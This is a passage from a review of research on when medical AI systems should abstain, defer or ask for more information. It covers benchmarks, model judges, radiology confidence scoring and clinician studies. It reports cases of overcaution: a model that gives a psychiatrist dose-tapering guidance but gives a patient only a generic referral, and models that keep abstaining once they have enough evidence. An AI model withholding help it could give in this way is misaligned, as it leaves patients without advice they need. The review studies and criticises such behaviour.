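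In the conversations, the safety prompt told models to recommend immediate care for urgent problems and to express uncertainty instead of speculating. Failures fell by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 points on the adversarial requests, where every model still failed more than half the time. The prompt didn't make the models needlessly cautious. When they had enough information, they asked for clarification or referred the patient on in an average of 3.5% of conversations under either prompt.

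### Models as judges

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the conversations and were also among the models tested. The main results use GPT-5.4's grades. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate on HealthBench, but its rate was only about 4 points lower than Grok 3's and Claude's.

The two judges' agreement on failures was 0.685, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each judge marked about 30% of replies as failures, they would have disagreed on about 13% of all replies, so a 4-point lead could easily depend on which model does the grading. Claude's 14-point lead on the adversarial requests is more secure because it is larger and came from a competitor's verdicts.

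*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a much worse result, in which language models barely agreed when giving absolute scores (0.04 on a similar scale). Yes-or-no verdicts are probably easier to agree on. Even so, two models that agree with each other can both disagree with doctors.

### Asking for missing information

In its interactive version, MediQ turns MedQA questions into consultations between two language models. One plays a patient who at first reveals only age, sex and main complaint. The other plays the doctor and can ask for more information, choose one of four answers or abstain. *Med-CAM* (Halevy, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answers about 80% of the questions correctly when it gets all the details at the start and 42% without the patient's information. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 56%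 and 37%.

Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. GPT-4 would average −0.16 points if it answered without the details, 0 if it abstained, and 0.60 if it first asked questions that brought out every detail. Abstaining would therefore be the best response on a test that allows only answering or abstaining, but in a consultation it would mean missing the chance to ask for the details.

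In one MediQ case, a 67-year-old woman has back pain and is gradually losing feeling in her legs, and the question asks for the next step in her care. A model that only had to decide whether to ask a question or answer chose surgery, which was wrong. A version that also had to state its confidence gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.8, exactly the threshold for answering. Another version, which had to consider alternatives to its first answer, reported a confidence of 0.6 and abstained.

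The simulated patient is a weak point of this design because it has only the information in the original exam question. When the model asked about recent injuries, the simulated patient replied that the context paragraph did not mention any, an answer a real patient is unlikely to give.

Halevy and colleagues also tested a confidence measure based on token probabilities. The model answers once with the patient's details and once with "N/A" in their place. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token in the first reply and qᵢ is the same for the second, the measure is

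r = (1/m) Σ pᵢ/qᵢ,

where m is the length of the shorter reply. A value close to 1 means that the model is about as confident without the patient's details as with them, so its confidence owes little to the patient. The model abstains if r is below a threshold.

On three of four small open models, this measure beat the prompted methods by up to 28 percentage points in accuracy on the questions answered. But Halevy and colleagues set the threshold to maximise accuracy on the development questions, requiring only that the model answer at least three of them. The largest gains may therefore come from very few answers.

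*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tests models on psychiatric cases presented in stages. Mistral-3.1-24B, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Gemma-3-4B made relatively few premature diagnoses, but they often kept abstaining after they had enough evidence. In general, the models that abstained more on incomplete cases also abstained more on complete ones. When the information arrived in stages, several models abstained more whether or not they had enough evidence.

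### Health records and medical images

In other clinical tasks, the information the model lacks is in a database. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets researchers question hospital records in plain English. A language model translates each question into a database query, runs it and returns the result along with the query. The model should decline to answer when a question has no valid query, for instance because the database doesn't hold the information.

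OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a small open model running on a laptop, answered 93 of 100 answerable questions correctly and declined 69 of 100 unanswerable ones (95% confidence interval about 59% to 77%). Claude Sonnet 4 got 94 of the answerable questions right, but Al Attrach and colleagues did not test it on the unanswerable ones.

Unanswerable questions make up 20% of the full test set that these samples come from. In 1,000 questions with that mix, gpt-oss-20B would fail to decline about 62 of the 200 unanswerable ones and would get about 56 of the 800 answerable ones wrong. More than half of its failures would therefore be on unanswerable questions, which the 93% accuracy figure does not cover. The test is easier for the model than a medical exam in one respect, because the model can inspect the database to see what it contains.

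Radiology offers a test of when a model should hand over a case. Datta's group at Ashoka University in India introduced the first version in 2025, in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. By November of that year, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% accuracy, above the trainees' 45% but far below the qualified radiologists' 83%, the group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

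The 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, also scores confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the group tested 16 models on 200 cases and has announced a full scientific paper. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model 758.

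A different model led on each of three measures. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the confidence-weighted index, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. This index assesses the model's decision to hand over a case, but a hospital would also need to know what the radiologist then does with it.

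The research team also found that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often. Since a confident error loses as many points as a confident correct answer gains, those models must have answered many cases they were more likely to get wrong than right. Open models and specialised medical models attempted nearly every case.

A model that reads medical images should at least abstain when it has no usable image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* tested this by replacing breast X-rays with a blank picture, an unrelated photo or no image. When asked how suspicious the image looked, the Qwen and InternVL models switched to "none of the above" in 75% to 100% of cases. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photo, and MedGemma seldom did so.

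### When withholding advice does harm

The safety prompt for Handler and colleagues' exams includes the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." This is true when a question has no correct option, but it is often false when the decision concerns a patient.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from saying too little as well as from giving bad advice. They built 100 cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Recommending a harmful action counts as an error of commission, and leaving out a beneficial one as an error of omission.

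In the revised version, with tests from 2026, the 24 main systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A hypothetical system that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the models had. Omissions accounted for over 80% of the severe errors.

Abstention alone can do little to prevent omissions. If a reply leaves out an essential test, withholding the reply still leaves the test unmentioned. Unless somebody else takes over the case, abstention could prevent at most the fifth of severe errors that are not omissions, and the patient would lose any good advice the reply contained.

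The 37% figure would probably be lower in everyday practice, because a doctor had found each of these cases difficult enough to consult a specialist. The automatic grader was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted if the model had only implied it. But it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is stronger evidence for the grader than Handler and colleagues offer for their judges.

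*IatroBench* (2026) studies the harm of withheld help. In its main example, as described in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), a model gave a psychiatrist detailed guidance on reducing a drug dose safely but gave a patient with the same problem a generic referral. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, so ignorance can't explain the referral, but a test that counted abstentions would have recorded it as caution.

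Whether such a referral does harm depends on whether the patient can use it. One *IatroBench* question concerns withdrawal from benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. Claude Opus refused to help but suggested seeking professional care. A model judge and two physicians, all using the same criteria, rated the harm of that refusal as zero. The referral would be useless to a patient who had already tried every way of reaching a prescriber, but the question doesn't include that detail.

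### How clinicians respond

Designers of systems that abstain often assume that a doctor will judge a deferred case as they would without the system. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) noted that earlier work had not modelled how deferring a case to people, or telling them it was deferred, affects their accuracy.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians. The task was to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI was a conventional prediction program, not a language model, and it scored each of the three conditions separately. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random,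 saw all the scores. For the others, the program hid its wrong scores and displayed "the model defers to you".

These are the results for the conditions on which the program was wrong or deferred, along with the clinicians' performance on the same conditions without AI:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
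| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding incorrect scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Out of every 100 needed treatments, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the program deferred. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for this illness, missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one.

The abstentions in this experiment were far better than those of the language models in exam tests. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong score, plus a few correct ones for realism, so abstention recall was 100% and precision was about 89%. Accuracy still did not recover fully. It remained 7 points below the result without AI, though this gap was not statistically significant.

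Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The visible scores may also have drawn their attention away from the conditions without scores.

Fatigue is another possible explanation, because the cases without AI always came first. The results for experienced users are evidence against this, because the rate of missed treatments when the program deferred was only 2 percentage points higher among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 points higher among the others. But that comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians. The cases were written descriptions in an online survey, so clinicians might behave differently on a ward.

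Doctors can also underuse the advice they get. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Including all its recommendations would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. Physicians who used the AI averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it.

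Patients and other users may react differently to abstention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that people generally find refusal messages frustrating, and that earlier studies of these reactions did not examine whether people later accept the advice a system does give. If a few refusals lead a patient to ignore later answers, a system that abstains at the right moments could still leave that patient worse off.

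### Cases, delays and staff

The value of an abstention also depends on local conditions that a benchmark doesn't contain, such as the share of questions that are unanswerable. Suppose a system abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. On a test where half of the questions are unanswerable, 93% of its abstentions are warranted. At the same rates, in a clinic where 20 of every 1,000 messages are unanswerable, it would abstain correctly on 14 and needlessly on 49, so only 22% of its abstentions would be warranted.

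HealthBench has the same limitation. If 90% of a clinic's incomplete messages were low-risk and 10% were urgent, the average failure rates from Handler and colleagues' test would give an overall failure rate of 75%. In an emergency department where 20% of such messages were low-risk and 80% were urgent, the overall rate would be 31%.

The harm caused by delay varies from patient to patient. The young man with chlamydia can usually wait two days for a reply, but the child with appendicitis can't. The confidence needed to justify an answer falls as waiting becomes more harmful, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both. Delay also depends on staffing. The system in the example would defer 63 of every 1,000 messages. If 1,000 arrived each day and a nurse could review 40 of the deferred ones, the backlog would grow by 23 a day, and the harm from each further abstention would increase with it.

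Finally, abstention reduces errors only if the people who receive the deferred cases do better on them than the model would. About four out of five of the unanimous MedQA answers that ProbeGuard withheld were correct. A person who got only 60% of those questions right would add errors, even though the abstentions caught most of the model's mistakes. Philipp and colleagues therefore say that researchers would have to measure the benefit of physician review, among other things, before treating abstention as a safety mechanism. A hospital could begin by running the system on past cases without showing anyone its output, then comparing the model's answers on the cases it would have deferred with the decisions of the staff who would receive them. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that the hospital would then have to repeat the comparison with staff who know that the system has deferred.
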